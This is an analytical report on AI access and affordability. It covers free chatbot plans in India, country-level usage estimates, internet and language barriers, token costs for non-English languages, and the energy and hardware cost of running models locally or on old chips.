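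The mix of uses also differs greatly from what a first-time user might want. Zhang and colleagues report that programming accounts for about half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by purpose, and technology for a fifth. Translation and health make up less than 1% each. How programmers respond to price is therefore weak evidence of how a farmer who wants a letter translated would respond. The results of companies giving away consumer plans are better evidence.

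### Free plans in India

India has had the largest giveaways. In October 2025, Google agreed with Reliance to give subscribers of Reliance's phone company, Jio, 18 months of Google AI Pro. Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*, values this at ₹35,100, or ₹1,950 a month. On 4 November 2025, OpenAI began giving away a year of ChatGPT Go, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). ChatGPT Go is a plan between the free tier and the standard subscription, and costs ₹399 a month in India (between $4 and $5). Customers of Airtel, another phone company, could get Perplexity Pro, a paid plan for an AI search service.

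These price cuts had almost nothing to do with the cost of electricity. A year of ChatGPT Go would have cost ₹4,788, or about $50, while halving the electricity used to answer 20 short questions a day would save 10 cents over the year.

ChatGPT did grow quickly in India. OpenAI counted more than 100 million weekly users there in February 2026. By November, India had become ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users, and its weekly users had doubled since January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). Those claims come from Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business. He gave neither the January number nor the November one, and doubling the 100 million wouldn't give the November total because that figure is from February.

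It is also unclear how much of this growth came from the free year. The offer began two months before the January baseline, so the baseline already includes anyone who signed up at the start. ChatGPT already had a free tier and would have kept it without the offer, so the offer made heavier use cheaper but didn't change the price of trying it. It may still have brought in new people through publicity or friends' recommendations.

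During the year, rivals were also giving away their own plans, and OpenAI released several new models. Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced adverts for adults on the free and Go plans in India. Singh attributed the growth to people finding "relevance and deep use cases". A fair test would compare India with similar countries that had no free year, but Singh offered no such comparison.

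User counts from different companies can't be added together, because someone with a Jio phone and a free ChatGPT plan may be counted by both Google and OpenAI. The phone-company offers also reach only people who already have a phone connection.

It is too early to know how many people value the plans enough to keep them at full price. The first free years ran out on 4 November 2026. In an interview The Economic Times published the day before, Singh called turning active users into paying subscribers a challenge and didn't say how many Indians pay. The plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the customer cancels, so the first subscriber counts will include some people who forgot to cancel.

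Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, reports that when some Indian subscribers tried to cancel, OpenAI offered them three months at ₹99 a month. The offer could appear after a customer gave price as the reason for leaving and named Gemini as the alternative. OpenAI evidently expects a price cut of three-quarters to keep some of these people, but ₹99 may not be low enough while Gemini is still free for many Jio subscribers. The Jio plans last until about spring 2027, and many of those subscribers won't have to decide whether to pay for an AI service until then.

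## Surveys and usage data: who lacks access and what stands in the way

Even without giveaways like those in India, most people who use AI pay nothing for it. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky, and in September OpenAI put the total at 1.2 billion. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. These totals overlap, because many people use both. Over 90% of American AI users use free chatbots, and the share is probably at least as high in poorer countries, where a subscription takes more of a person's income.

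When people have a phone and an internet connection but don't use AI, the reason is probably not the price of getting started. Price can still limit how much people use AI and how good a model they get.

### Use by country

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, up one percentage point from the previous quarter, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). That is about a billion of the roughly 5.3 billion people of that age. ChatGPT alone had about a billion users in June, which suggests that Microsoft's estimate is too low, but the gap may be small because ChatGPT's total also includes people over 64 and people with more than one account.

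AI use is much more common in rich countries. Most of the figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). A report on the same data by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) puts use at 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 13.4% in Thailand. The table compares Microsoft's averages for the Global North and the Global South, loose terms for richer and poorer countries.

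| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap, in percentage points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft reports, but the ratio between them has hardly changed. Users per head grew by about 5% in both groups between the first and second quarters of 2026. The ratio is probably the fairer measure of whether poorer countries are catching up.

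### How Microsoft and Anthropic measure use

Microsoft doesn't ask people whether they use AI. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain that the company starts from records of Windows computers whose owners share diagnostic data. The researchers count how many of these people visit any of 19 AI services, leave out anyone with under 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, and then scale the result up to the whole population:

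AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile factor

Suppose 30% of Microsoft's users in a country use AI and 40% of the population has a computer. Then 12% of the population uses AI on a computer. If the country's mobile web traffic is 1.5 times its desktop traffic, the method estimates that 18% of the population uses AI on a mobile device. Assuming that the two groups overlap only by chance, it subtracts 12% × 18%, or about 2%, for a total of 28%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger, which would make the result slightly too high.

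The method is weakest in the poorest countries. It converts computers per person to a scale that starts at 0.1, so the country with the fewest computers scores 10% even if only one person in a hundred has one. Countries with too little data get their region's average. Burundi, for example, gets the 6.4% average for eight East African countries. Dividing 6.4% by the small share of Burundians who are online implies that 55% of online Burundians use AI, compared with 46% of online Norwegians. The Burundi figure can't be right, and figures for individual low-income countries need a lot of caution.

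Errors can also make AI use look too low. In countries where many people refuse to share data, mainly in Europe, Microsoft blends the local figure with the world average. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure leaves out AI features inside other software, so someone who only uses AI inside a messaging app may not count as a user. According to the blog AIport, China's official statistics for 2025 put generative AI use at about 36.5% of the population, more than double Microsoft's figure. Microsoft's data from China are incomplete, and its list of services includes DeepSeek but not Doubao, ByteDance's popular chatbot.

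Anthropic's usage index covers only Claude. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means that people there use Claude as much as the world average. Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher GDP per head score about 0.7% higher. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person. The next table compares some of the scores Anthropic published in September 2025 with Microsoft's estimates for about the same time.

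| Country | Claude use, relative to population | People using any AI | The same, relative to the world average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.6 | 58.6% | 3.9 |
| Canada | 2.9 | 33.5% | 2.2 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 | 11.7% | 0.8 |
| India | 0.27 | 14.2% | 0.9 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 | 8.7% (regional average) | 0.6 |

By Microsoft's measure, Indians were almost as likely to use AI as people elsewhere, but by Anthropic's, they used about a quarter as much Claude as India's population would predict. This is partly because Microsoft counts people and Anthropic counts use, so heavy use raises only Anthropic's figure. Claude is also just one product, popular with programmers, and ChatGPT may have a much larger market share in India than in Canada. Still, the comparison fits the idea that poorer countries are further behind in heavy use of strong models than in first use of any model.

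Anthropic (2026) still considered uneven use across countries "well-explained by GDP per capita" in January 2026. A blog post, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), disputes this. Misra and colleagues' country figures give some support to both, because income predicts use well on average but badly for many individual countries. The rank correlation between GDP per head and AI use is 0.83, where 1 would mean that richer countries always have higher use. But Jordan, at 25.4%, nearly matched Denmark's 26.7% on a fifteenth of the income, while Armenia, almost twice as rich as Jordan, was at 6.2%.

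A correlation between income and AI use also doesn't show that price holds people back. Rich countries have better internet connections, more schooling and more office jobs, all of which are linked to AI use regardless of what a token costs.

### People who could use AI for free and don't

The clearest case is the United States, where nearly everyone can get online and free chatbots are easy to find, yet Microsoft estimates that only 33.0% of working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026. Even if the true share were one and a half times that, about half of working-age Americans would not be using AI despite the free options.

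Use also differs between places where the price is the same. In the first quarter of 2026, 48.6% of working-age Norwegians used AI, compared with 31.2% of Danes. Some of that gap may come from Microsoft's blending, but the two countries have similar incomes and internet connections, and both get the same free chatbots. Misra and colleagues suggest that public attitudes, education, workplace habits and regulation could explain why Denmark and the United States fall below the trend for their income. Older Americans paid no more than anyone else, but in Pew Research Center surveys that Misra and colleagues also cite, only 6% of those aged 65 and over had used ChatGPT, compared with 23% of all adults.

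Jobs also affect how much people use AI. Within the United States, people in Washington, DC, used Claude 3.8 times as much as the city's population would predict, and Utah was close behind. Anthropic found that states with more computer and mathematical workers used Claude more. It also found that the differences between states were shrinking, and estimated that if this continued, use per person would be equal across the country in two to five years. A subscription has the same price in every state, so differences in price can't explain these gaps, although people in richer states can afford it more easily.

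Usage records cover only people who use AI, so they can't show why others don't. A person may see no need for it, distrust it, not know how to start, or live with someone who uses it for them. Price could still play a part if someone tries a weak free model, gets a poor answer and gives up. That person would show up as a non-user with no need for AI, although a better model might have kept them. Cheaper inference could help if companies used the savings to offer stronger models for free.

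The best evidence that cost and ease of access attract new users comes from DeepSeek, whose free chatbot became popular in January 2025. Misra and colleagues estimate that the share of working-age Chinese people using AI then rose from 8% to 20%, while the American share stayed at about 25%. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* also links DeepSeek's spread in Africa to its accessibility. But ChatGPT also had a free tier, so the price of basic use alone can't explain why these people started using DeepSeek. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so DeepSeek was the first strong chatbot many Chinese users could easily get, and it worked well in their language.

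### Electricity, a connection and a phone

About 2.2 billion people are offline, according to *Measuring digital development* (2025), the yearly statistics from ITU, the UN's telecoms agency. UN DESA's *Progress and Gaps* (2025), which summarizes the same data, reports that 96% of them live in low- and middle-income countries. In high-income countries 94% of people are online, compared with 23% in low-income countries, according to CADE's *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion*. In towns 85% of people are online, compared with 58% in the countryside.

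Mobile broadband covers more than 96% of the world's population, according to ITU (2025), which leaves at most about 330 million people out of range. So more than 1.8 billion of the 2.2 billion people who are offline could get a signal. They may lack a phone, money for data or electricity for charging, or may not know what they would do online. CADE describes affordability and digital skills as the largest barriers to a useful connection, and mobile broadband is still unaffordable in about 60% of low- and middle-income countries.

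Connection quality also differs between countries. Many low-income countries still rely mainly on 3G, and 5G covers 4% of people in low-income countries, compared with 84% in high-income countries. Typing to a chatbot needs very little data and should work on 3G, but sending photos, talking to a voice assistant or uploading a long document is harder. These may be the features that would help someone who doesn't read well.

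Microsoft's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap in AI use comes from the gap in connections.

| | Global North | Global South | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| People online | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| People with basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 |
| AI users, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |
| AI users as a share of people online | 30.5% | 23.4% | 1.30 |

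AI use is 1.79 times as common in the North as in the South, but only 1.30 times as common among people who are online. Differences in internet access therefore account for slightly more than half of the gap in proportional terms. If everyone offline in the South got a connection and used AI at the same rate as those already online, the share of people there who use AI would rise by about half, from 15.4% to 23.4%. Halving the electricity used for inference would raise total use by at most 7%, based on the highest estimate of price elasticity, and much of that increase would come from people who already use AI.

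Both halves of this comparison probably overstate how much internet connections matter for AI use. Microsoft uses computer ownership and mobile traffic to calculate its estimates, so estimated AI use will rise with connections to some extent, whatever people actually do. People who are still offline also tend to be poorer, older and more rural than those online, so they would probably take up AI more slowly if they got connected. Misra and colleagues make the same point about skills.

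Misra and colleagues also looked at the 15 countries with the fewest people online among those with enough data for a separate estimate. On average, 9% of working-age people in these countries used AI, but 23% of those who were online did, compared with 20% of people online elsewhere. In Zambia, 12% of working-age people used AI, but 34% of those online did. In Pakistan, the figures were 10% and 33%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in such countries is internet access, not a lack of interest. The scale that starts at 0.1 may have inflated some of these figures, but Google searches for ChatGPT are also unusually common in Pakistan and Nepal, and that evidence doesn't depend on Windows computers.

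### Languages that cost more and work less well

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides access to AI into resourcing (computing and money), technical usability (things like a simple chat window) and utility (whether a model does what a person needs, including in their own language). Cheaper inference directly helps only with resourcing, so a person can be online and still find that a chatbot handles their language badly.

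Japan shows how much language can affect AI use. On a common test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 70% of questions correctly in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023. GPT-4o scored 89% and 80% in 2024. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese. Over roughly the same time, AI use in Japan rose from about 17% of working-age people in the first half of 2025 to 22.5% in early 2026 and 24.7% in the second quarter. In South Korea, use rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models.

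Microsoft treats AI models' improved language skills as a main cause of the growth in Asia. The timing fits, and neither country had lacked money, phones or free chatbots. But the new models had also improved in other ways, and OpenAI had added a popular image generator in the spring of 2025, both of which could also have contributed. A stricter test would compare growth in use between languages in which the models improved and those in which they didn't, in countries with similar incomes.

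Microsoft tracks performance with a test in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. An average across them can hide a poor result in one. The test also omits most of the world's languages, such as Chichewa, which most Malawians speak.

Some languages also cost more because their text takes more tokens. Before a model reads a text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. Developers build the list from the strings of characters that occur most often in a large collection of text, most of it in English and a few other languages. A common English word usually gets its own token, while a word in a language that rarely appears in the collection breaks into several. Some scripts can raise the count further, because computers store a plain Latin letter in one byte and a Hindi or Burmese letter in three. If the list has no entry for a word or its parts, the tokenizer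 can fall back on single bytes, and a ten-letter Burmese word could then take 30 tokens.

The fifteenfold difference that Aun and colleagues cite is an extreme case. Sellers bill by the token, so the cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens. Twenty short questions a day cost about $10 a year at the average price that human users paid on OpenRouter. The same questions cost $30 in a language that needs three times as many tokens, and $150 in one that needs fifteen times as many. The extra tokens also take more electricity and hardware time, fill the model's memory sooner and make answers slower.

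More efficient chips and serving software don't reduce this penalty. If halving the cost of inference halves everyone's prices, a Burmese speaker still pays several times as much as an English speaker for the same answer. A better tokenizer would reduce the number of tokens, saving both electricity and chip time. But new tokenizers don't always lower customers' costs. The one Anthropic introduced with Claude Sonnet 5 narrowed the gap between English and Chinese by making English more expensive.

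Free users aren't billed for tokens, but they may still be affected when their language needs more of them. If each answer takes three times as many tokens, a company with a fixed budget for free use has to set a lower limit or offer a smaller model. Smaller models are probably also weaker in small languages, because they have less capacity to store what they learned from rare text. If savings in hardware time let companies put larger models on the free tier, speakers of these languages could therefore benefit more than the price list suggests.

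### Where price does matter

Ostrovsky explains that free chatbots use little computing power to reason before they answer. Free and paid users differ most in how much of this reasoning they get, since longer reasoning improved Claude Haiku 5.5's test results but made each task about six times as expensive. A free user, such as someone with a free Gemini account, gets quick answers from a small model, which are fine for a letter or a recipe but much worse for a difficult medical or legal question.

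Someone who sends 20 requests a day, each with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, would pay $3.30 a year for Claude Haiku 5.5 at API prices and $66 for Gemini 4 Argon. If Argon also writes 10,000 reasoning tokens each time, the bill rises to almost $800. A large cut in the cost of reasoning would make a real difference to people who can't pay that, but saving electricity alone wouldn't lower the cost that much.

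Schools, clinics and small software companies often pay by the token even when their users pay nothing. A school with 1,000 pupils that runs its own study assistant would make two million requests a year if each pupil asked ten questions of the same length on each of 200 school days. The table gives the cost at November 2026 prices for a language that takes as many tokens as English and for one that takes three times as many.

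| Model | Cost per year | Per pupil | Per pupil, at three times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $900 | $0.90 | $2.70 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $18,000 | $18 | $54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $72,000 | $72 | $216 |

A school in a poor country might be able to afford the first row, at least for lessons in English. Most could not afford the others. If Haiku's price matched its serving cost, halving electricity use would save the school about $30 a year. Halving the chip time as well would save about $450, enough to let every pupil ask twice as many questions.

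A clinic may not want to send patients' records to a foreign company. Solaiman and colleagues note that running a model on one's own machines gives more privacy and control, but at early-2025 prices the chips needed to run DeepSeek's V3 cost at least $256,000. Small models that fit on an ordinary computer are cheaper but less capable.

Small developers face the same prices with less certainty about income. An app that answers farmers' questions has to pay for every answer, even if no farmer pays for the app. At Haiku's price, 100,000 users asking five questions a day would cost about $82,000 a year. That is only 82 cents per user per year, but the total may equal several salaries at a start-up in a poor country. Cheaper small models have made some of these apps possible that weren't at 2023 prices, and further price cuts would probably help more. The usage data don't measure how many such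 apps exist or whom they reach.

### A month of AI in Malawi

Malawi's GDP per head is $602 a year, or about $50 a month, according to Misra and colleagues. Average household income per head is lower, because GDP also includes what companies and the government earn. The poorest households have much less. If the poorest 40% received 20% of all income, they would average about $25 a month each. According to ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond*, a data plan costs the poorest 40% of a population a much larger share of their income than it costs average earners.

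The next table compares the monthly cost of AI with both incomes. The data price is the African average from *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, about 5% of monthly income for a gigabyte, and Malawi's may well be higher. The subscription prices are Indian ones, converted to dollars. The phone is assumed to cost $60, spread over three years.

| Item, per month | Cost | Share of $50 | Share of $25 |
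|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for 20 short answers a day | 1–2 cents | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| The same answers at the average API price | 83 cents | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Phone | $1.70 | 3% | 7% |
| One gigabyte of mobile data | $2.50 | 5% | 10% |
| ChatGPT Go | $4.20 | 8% | 17% |
| Google AI Pro | $20 | 41% | 81% |
| 20 long reasoning answers a day from Gemini 4 Argon, at API prices | $66 | 132% | 265% |

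Halving the electricity used for AI inference would save a light user less than a cent a month. Lowering the price of a gigabyte of data to the UN's target of 2% of income would save $1.50, about 200 times as much.

Light text chat would use only a little of the gigabyte. A 300-word answer is about two kilobytes of text. Even if the app sends 25 times that much for each answer, 600 answers come to 30 megabytes, which cost about 8 cents. At that level of use, the tokens are worth more than the data, so cheaper tokens would matter if Malawians had to pay for them, but the free tier covers this kind of use.

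Google AI Pro would take two-fifths of an average income in Malawi, or a fifth at half price, and few people would pay that for a chatbot. ChatGPT Go is closer to what a salaried worker might buy, and cutting its price by a third or a half could plausibly win some customers. OpenAI sets prices for plans like Go to suit the local market, as its ₹99 offer in India showed, and serving a Malawian costs it about as much as serving an American. How cheap a paid plan gets in Malawi therefore depends on competition and on how much OpenAI wants customers there, as well as on improvements in chips.

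Misra and colleagues' figures imply that only about one Malawian in five is online. To use a chatbot, the rest would have to spend about $4.20 a month on a phone and a gigabyte of data, or 17% of income for someone living on $25 a month. They would face that cost even if chatbots were free and inference used no electricity.

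## Tests of running models on one's own hardware

People who run an open-weight model on their own phone or computer don't buy tokens, so no seller can keep part of a saving. If they already own the machine, the only cost of another answer is electricity, and Altman expects the same to become true of AI in general. If saving electricity noticeably lowers anyone's bill, it should lower theirs.

### Why a desk machine uses more energy per token

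A busy server splits the work of reading a model's weights among many users, while a personal computer does all of that work for one person.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, has 35 gigabytes of weights. Adolf estimates that reading them once takes about 1.1 joules with the stacked memory in data-centre chips and about 3.9 joules with ordinary graphics memory. If 32 people share the data-centre chip, each person accounts for about 0.03 joules. These figures are rough because they rely on memory measurements from 2017.

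Adolf also uses Apple's own tests of its Mac Studio desktop computers. The newest, with an M5 Ultra chip, drew up to 300 watts and generated about 20 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter model, or about 15 joules per token. A 500-token answer would take 2 watt-hours, six times Altman's figure for ChatGPT. This is an upper limit, because it assumes peak power and 16-bit weights, and 4-bit weights would probably cut it by a factor of three or four. The older M3 Ultra used about 16 joules per token, so the new chip is much faster but uses almost as much electricity per token.

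The best test is *Intelligence per Watt*, which compares the same models on Apple's M4 Max and Nvidia's B200. With one request at a time, the B200 did 1.6 to 2.3 times as much work per joule. Serving 64 requests together cut its energy per query by a further factor of 12 to 20. Multiplying the two suggests that a busy B200 is about 30 times as energy-efficient as a Mac with one user.

The 240 watts recorded for the M4 Max in one of these tests may be too high, because it is more than Apple measured on the larger M3 Ultra. Even if the true figure were half that, the gap would still be about 15-fold.

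*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) gives a smaller gap, with queries on a Mac Studio using 3.7 to 6.4 times as much energy as queries to commercial models. But the energy figure for the cloud queries is a single estimate from the literature, applied to all three commercial models, and the Mac ran different models from the cloud.

*GreenBench* (2026) claims the opposite, that an Apple M4 Pro uses 16 to 44 times less energy per token than data-centre chips. The claim rests on a reading of 0.47 watts for the processor and graphics unit together while they generate text. *Intelligence per Watt* reports that an iPhone draws about 20 times as much for the same kind of work, so the reading is almost certainly wrong. The comparison then assumes that the whole computer draws 10 watts, which nobody measured.

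Running models locally can still save energy if people use smaller models. *Intelligence per Watt* simulates a day of 80 million queries in which software sends the easier ones to small models on M4 Max machines and the rest to a 235-billion-parameter model in the cloud. If the software chooses correctly 80% of the time, energy use falls by 64% and cost by 59%. Most of these savings come from using smaller models, and a data centre could run the same small models with less energy.

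### A laptop at a household tariff

*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on a mid-range graphics card in a desktop PC. The card used 1.9 joules per token and generated 69 tokens per second. A $700 laptop would run the model more slowly, and its other parts would need power too. Assuming the laptop draws 45 watts in total and generates 15 tokens per second, it would use 3 joules per token, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours per million tokens.

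The table compares the cost of a million output tokens with API prices from November 2026. The higher tariff is a Californian household rate from *Best Personal AI Hardware*, a website that tests home AI machines with a power meter at the wall socket.

| Item | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Laptop's electricity at 20 cents per kWh | $0.17 |
| Laptop's electricity at 39 cents per kWh | $0.33 |
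| Laptop's price, if it writes day and night for four years | $0.37 |
| Laptop's price, if it writes 20 answers a day for four years | $60 |
| GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, from Doubleword | $0.18 |

At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the laptop's electricity alone costs about as much as Doubleword charges for a far larger model, and Doubleword's price also covers chips and profit. Hosted small models can be even cheaper. In August 2025, OpenRouter listed Qwen3-8B, which is twice the size of the laptop's model, at 14 cents.

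Generating 20 answers of 400 tokens each day on the laptop uses 49 cents' worth of electricity a year, and the same answers from GPT-6 Luna cost about $1.50. Someone who already owns the laptop saves about a dollar a year by running the model at home. Halving the energy per token would save another 24 cents.

Speed matters more to this user than the cost of electricity. In Zähl and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 4B wrote about four times as many tokens per prompt with reasoning switched on and used four times as much energy. On the laptop, the average answer would take two minutes instead of half a minute, while the electricity would cost a small fraction of a cent either way. Google's Gemma 4 E2B used about half as much energy per token as Qwen3.5 4B and was nearly twice as fast, so its user would notice the shorter wait but probably not the lower bill.

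### When buying hardware beats paying by the token

An organisation with many users can keep a machine much busier. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, worked out how long it takes for hardware to pay for itself:

months to break even = hardware price ÷ (monthly API bill − monthly electricity bill)

They assumed that the machine runs at full speed during office hours, that power costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that a third of the tokens are input. The API bill is what it would cost to get the machine's maximum output from a commercial model.

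| Open model | Hardware | Months to break even against GPT-5 | Against Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | one RTX 5090 graphics card, $2,000 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | two A100 chips, $30,000 | 31 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2 | sixteen A100 chips, $240,000 | 69 | 8.7 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that small models pay off within about three months, but they compare them with expensive closed models. An organisation content with an open model could instead pay a host to run it. In August 2025, OpenRouter listed gpt-oss-120b at 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. At those prices, the two A100s would take 60 years to pay for themselves. The RTX 5090 would take about seven years at the hosted price of Qwen3-32B, a model of nearly the same size as Qwen3-30B.

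A payback time of sixty years is too pessimistic, because Pan and colleagues assume the two A100s produce only 220 tokens per second. With many simultaneous users, batching could raise that perhaps fivefold. The chips would then pay for themselves in eight or nine years, though they would probably be obsolete by then.

The assumption of full use also makes buying the hardware look more economical than it is. Pan and colleagues say small companies use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but the RTX 5090 can produce 114 million. A company that uses 10 million would need 29 months to break even against GPT-5, and could buy the same number of tokens from Qwen3-32B for $3.33 a month. The calculation also leaves out staff and maintenance, which can easily cost a small organisation more than the graphics card.

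Electricity makes up only about a quarter of the cost of buying and running an RTX 5090 during office hours, if the card lasts four years. Power comes to about $15 a month and the card to $42. Electricity's share is higher than the 7% in Epoch's model because a consumer card costs much less than a data-centre chip and a small office pays more for power.

The case for local hardware is stronger for the school with 1,000 pupils that would pay $900 a year for Claude Haiku 5.5. Its two million answers a year come to a billion output tokens, which one RTX 5090 could just about generate in 200 school days of eight hours. A PC with that card might cost $3,000 and use about $138 worth of electricity a year, so it would pay for itself in about four years if a teacher maintained it for free. Halving its electricity use would save $69 a year. Solaiman and colleagues list other advantages of local hosting,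 such as having no usage limits and a model that doesn't change without warning.

### Serving a large model on discarded chips

Cao and colleagues built a cluster from 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 chips, which date from 2018, and used servers and network cards. The cluster cost $32,000 in 2024, and a copy would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026, when V100s sold for about $60 each. A new server with eight B200s cost $600,000.

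A V100 has only 16 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a 70-billion-parameter model. Cao and colleagues wrote serving software that gives each chip as little as one of the model's 80 layers and passes the results from one chip to the next. The servers' main processors handle the transfers, so the V100s don't have to stop computing to send data.

The table shows the cost in cents, over three years, of processing a million tokens with long prompts and short answers. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

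| Power supply | Electricity, V100s | Chips, V100s | Total, V100s | Electricity share | Total, new B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, grid | 7 | 5 | 12 | 58% | 17 |
| China, wind farm | 10 | 5 | 16 | 63% | 17 |
| United States | 20 | 5 | 26 | 77% | 18 |
| Brazil | 28 | 5 | 33 | 85% | 18 |

Electricity is at most a few per cent of the cost on the B200s but well over half on the V100s in every region, because the V100s are nearly free and use about 40 times as much energy per token. Whether old chips are worth running therefore depends on a region's power price.

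Two of the regional figures look wrong. Cao and colleagues list the same tariff of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for the Chinese grid and the wind farm, so both rows should show an electricity cost of 9 or 10 cents. Brazil's tariff is only slightly above the American one, so its electricity should cost about 21 cents, not 28.

The chip column also counts only the 128 chips. Including the rest of the $22,000 cluster raises the capital cost from 5 cents to 15 and lowers electricity's share of the total to 56% in the United States and 31% on the Chinese grid. The V100s then cost more per token than new B200s in all four cases. But they cost less on short prompts with long answers, at about 13 cents on the Chinese grid and 21 cents in the United States, compared with 26 cents for the B200s. The V100 electricity costs may be too low, since they imply that each chip draws about 60 watts, a fifth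 of its rated power.

The cluster had 58 incidents in a year. Restarts fixed 50, and the other eight needed new parts. If answers are long, a cluster running at a third of its capacity could answer 20 questions a day for about 9,000 people. With its cost spread over four years and American electricity prices, that would come to roughly $1 to $1.70 per person a year. The same use of GPT-6 Luna would cost about $1.50 and wouldn't need an engineer for maintenance.

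The model is also old. In the benchmark scores that Pan and colleagues collected, Llama 3.3 70B, a slightly newer model of the same size, answered 50% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, and Qwen3-30B answered 71%. Someone with $22,000 could buy several PCs with an RTX 5090 and run Qwen3-30B. Discarded chips may still make sense where power is very cheap or where export rules and shortages keep new chips out of reach. But Cao and colleagues point out that the price of discarded chips would probably rise if many people bought them.

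### What a cheap device can run

A model's size in memory is roughly its number of parameters times the bits used for each one, so a billion parameters at 4 bits take half a gigabyte. The next table uses average scores from *Intelligence per Watt* on four sets of questions, covering chat, everyday reasoning, general knowledge and graduate-level subjects. The device prices are approximate.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Average score | Device with enough memory | Price of device |
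|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2 GB | 50% | iPhone 16 Pro (8 GB) | $1,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 58% | Laptop with 16 GB | $700 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 GB | 67% | PC with a 16 GB graphics card | $1,200 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60 GB | 72% | M4 Max computer with 128 GB | several thousand dollars |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best commercial models at the time, scored 80%. The gap is smaller for ordinary conversation, where another AI model judged GPT-OSS-20B's answers at least as good as those of a 235-billion-parameter model 77% of the time. *Intelligence per Watt* also reports that local models can handle 88.7% of queries, but that figure assumes someone always picks the best answer from more than 20 models, which no user could do.

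The best model that could run locally handled 23% of the queries in 2023 and 71% in 2025. In the blog post *tokens too cheap to meter*, the programmer jyn (2026) extends recent trends in chips, software and model design, and expects ordinary hardware to run models as good as today's best within three to six years. Even if models improve that quickly, the hardware could cost more than jyn expects, because local models need a lot of memory and server memory cost several times as much in early 2026 as a year earlier.

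Phones matter most for wider access, but they are also the most limited devices. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, which cost about $1,300 at launch. Each model ran 30 times in each of two 4-bit formats, writing summaries of up to 100 tokens. All eight ran without crashing, but those with 8 or 9 billion parameters took well over ten seconds per summary. Ehsani and colleagues consider models of up to about 3 billion parameters fast enough for conversation.

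Slow responses are a bigger problem than battery use. Even the largest model used little more than 300 joules per summary, less than a tenth of a watt-hour. *AgentStop* (2026) cites tests in which a 2-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 14 Pro used about 0.1% of the battery per 100 tokens, so 20 answers of 400 tokens would use about 8% of a charge. In *Intelligence per Watt*, an iPhone 16 Pro took 37 seconds per query with Qwen3-4B, while an M4 Max took 3.5 seconds. The phone used less than half as much energy but answered fewer questions correctly, 38% compared with 44.5%.

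Energy efficiency and memory use don't always improve together. OLMoE, one of the models Ehsani tested, has 7 billion parameters but uses only about a billion for each token. Its energy use was close to that of a 1- or 2-billion-parameter model, yet the phone still had to hold all 7 billion in memory. Of the two 4-bit formats, the one that took less memory used slightly more energy and ran more slowly. Saving energy alone doesn't let a model run on a cheaper phone, but reducing its memory use might, even if it then drains the battery a little faster.

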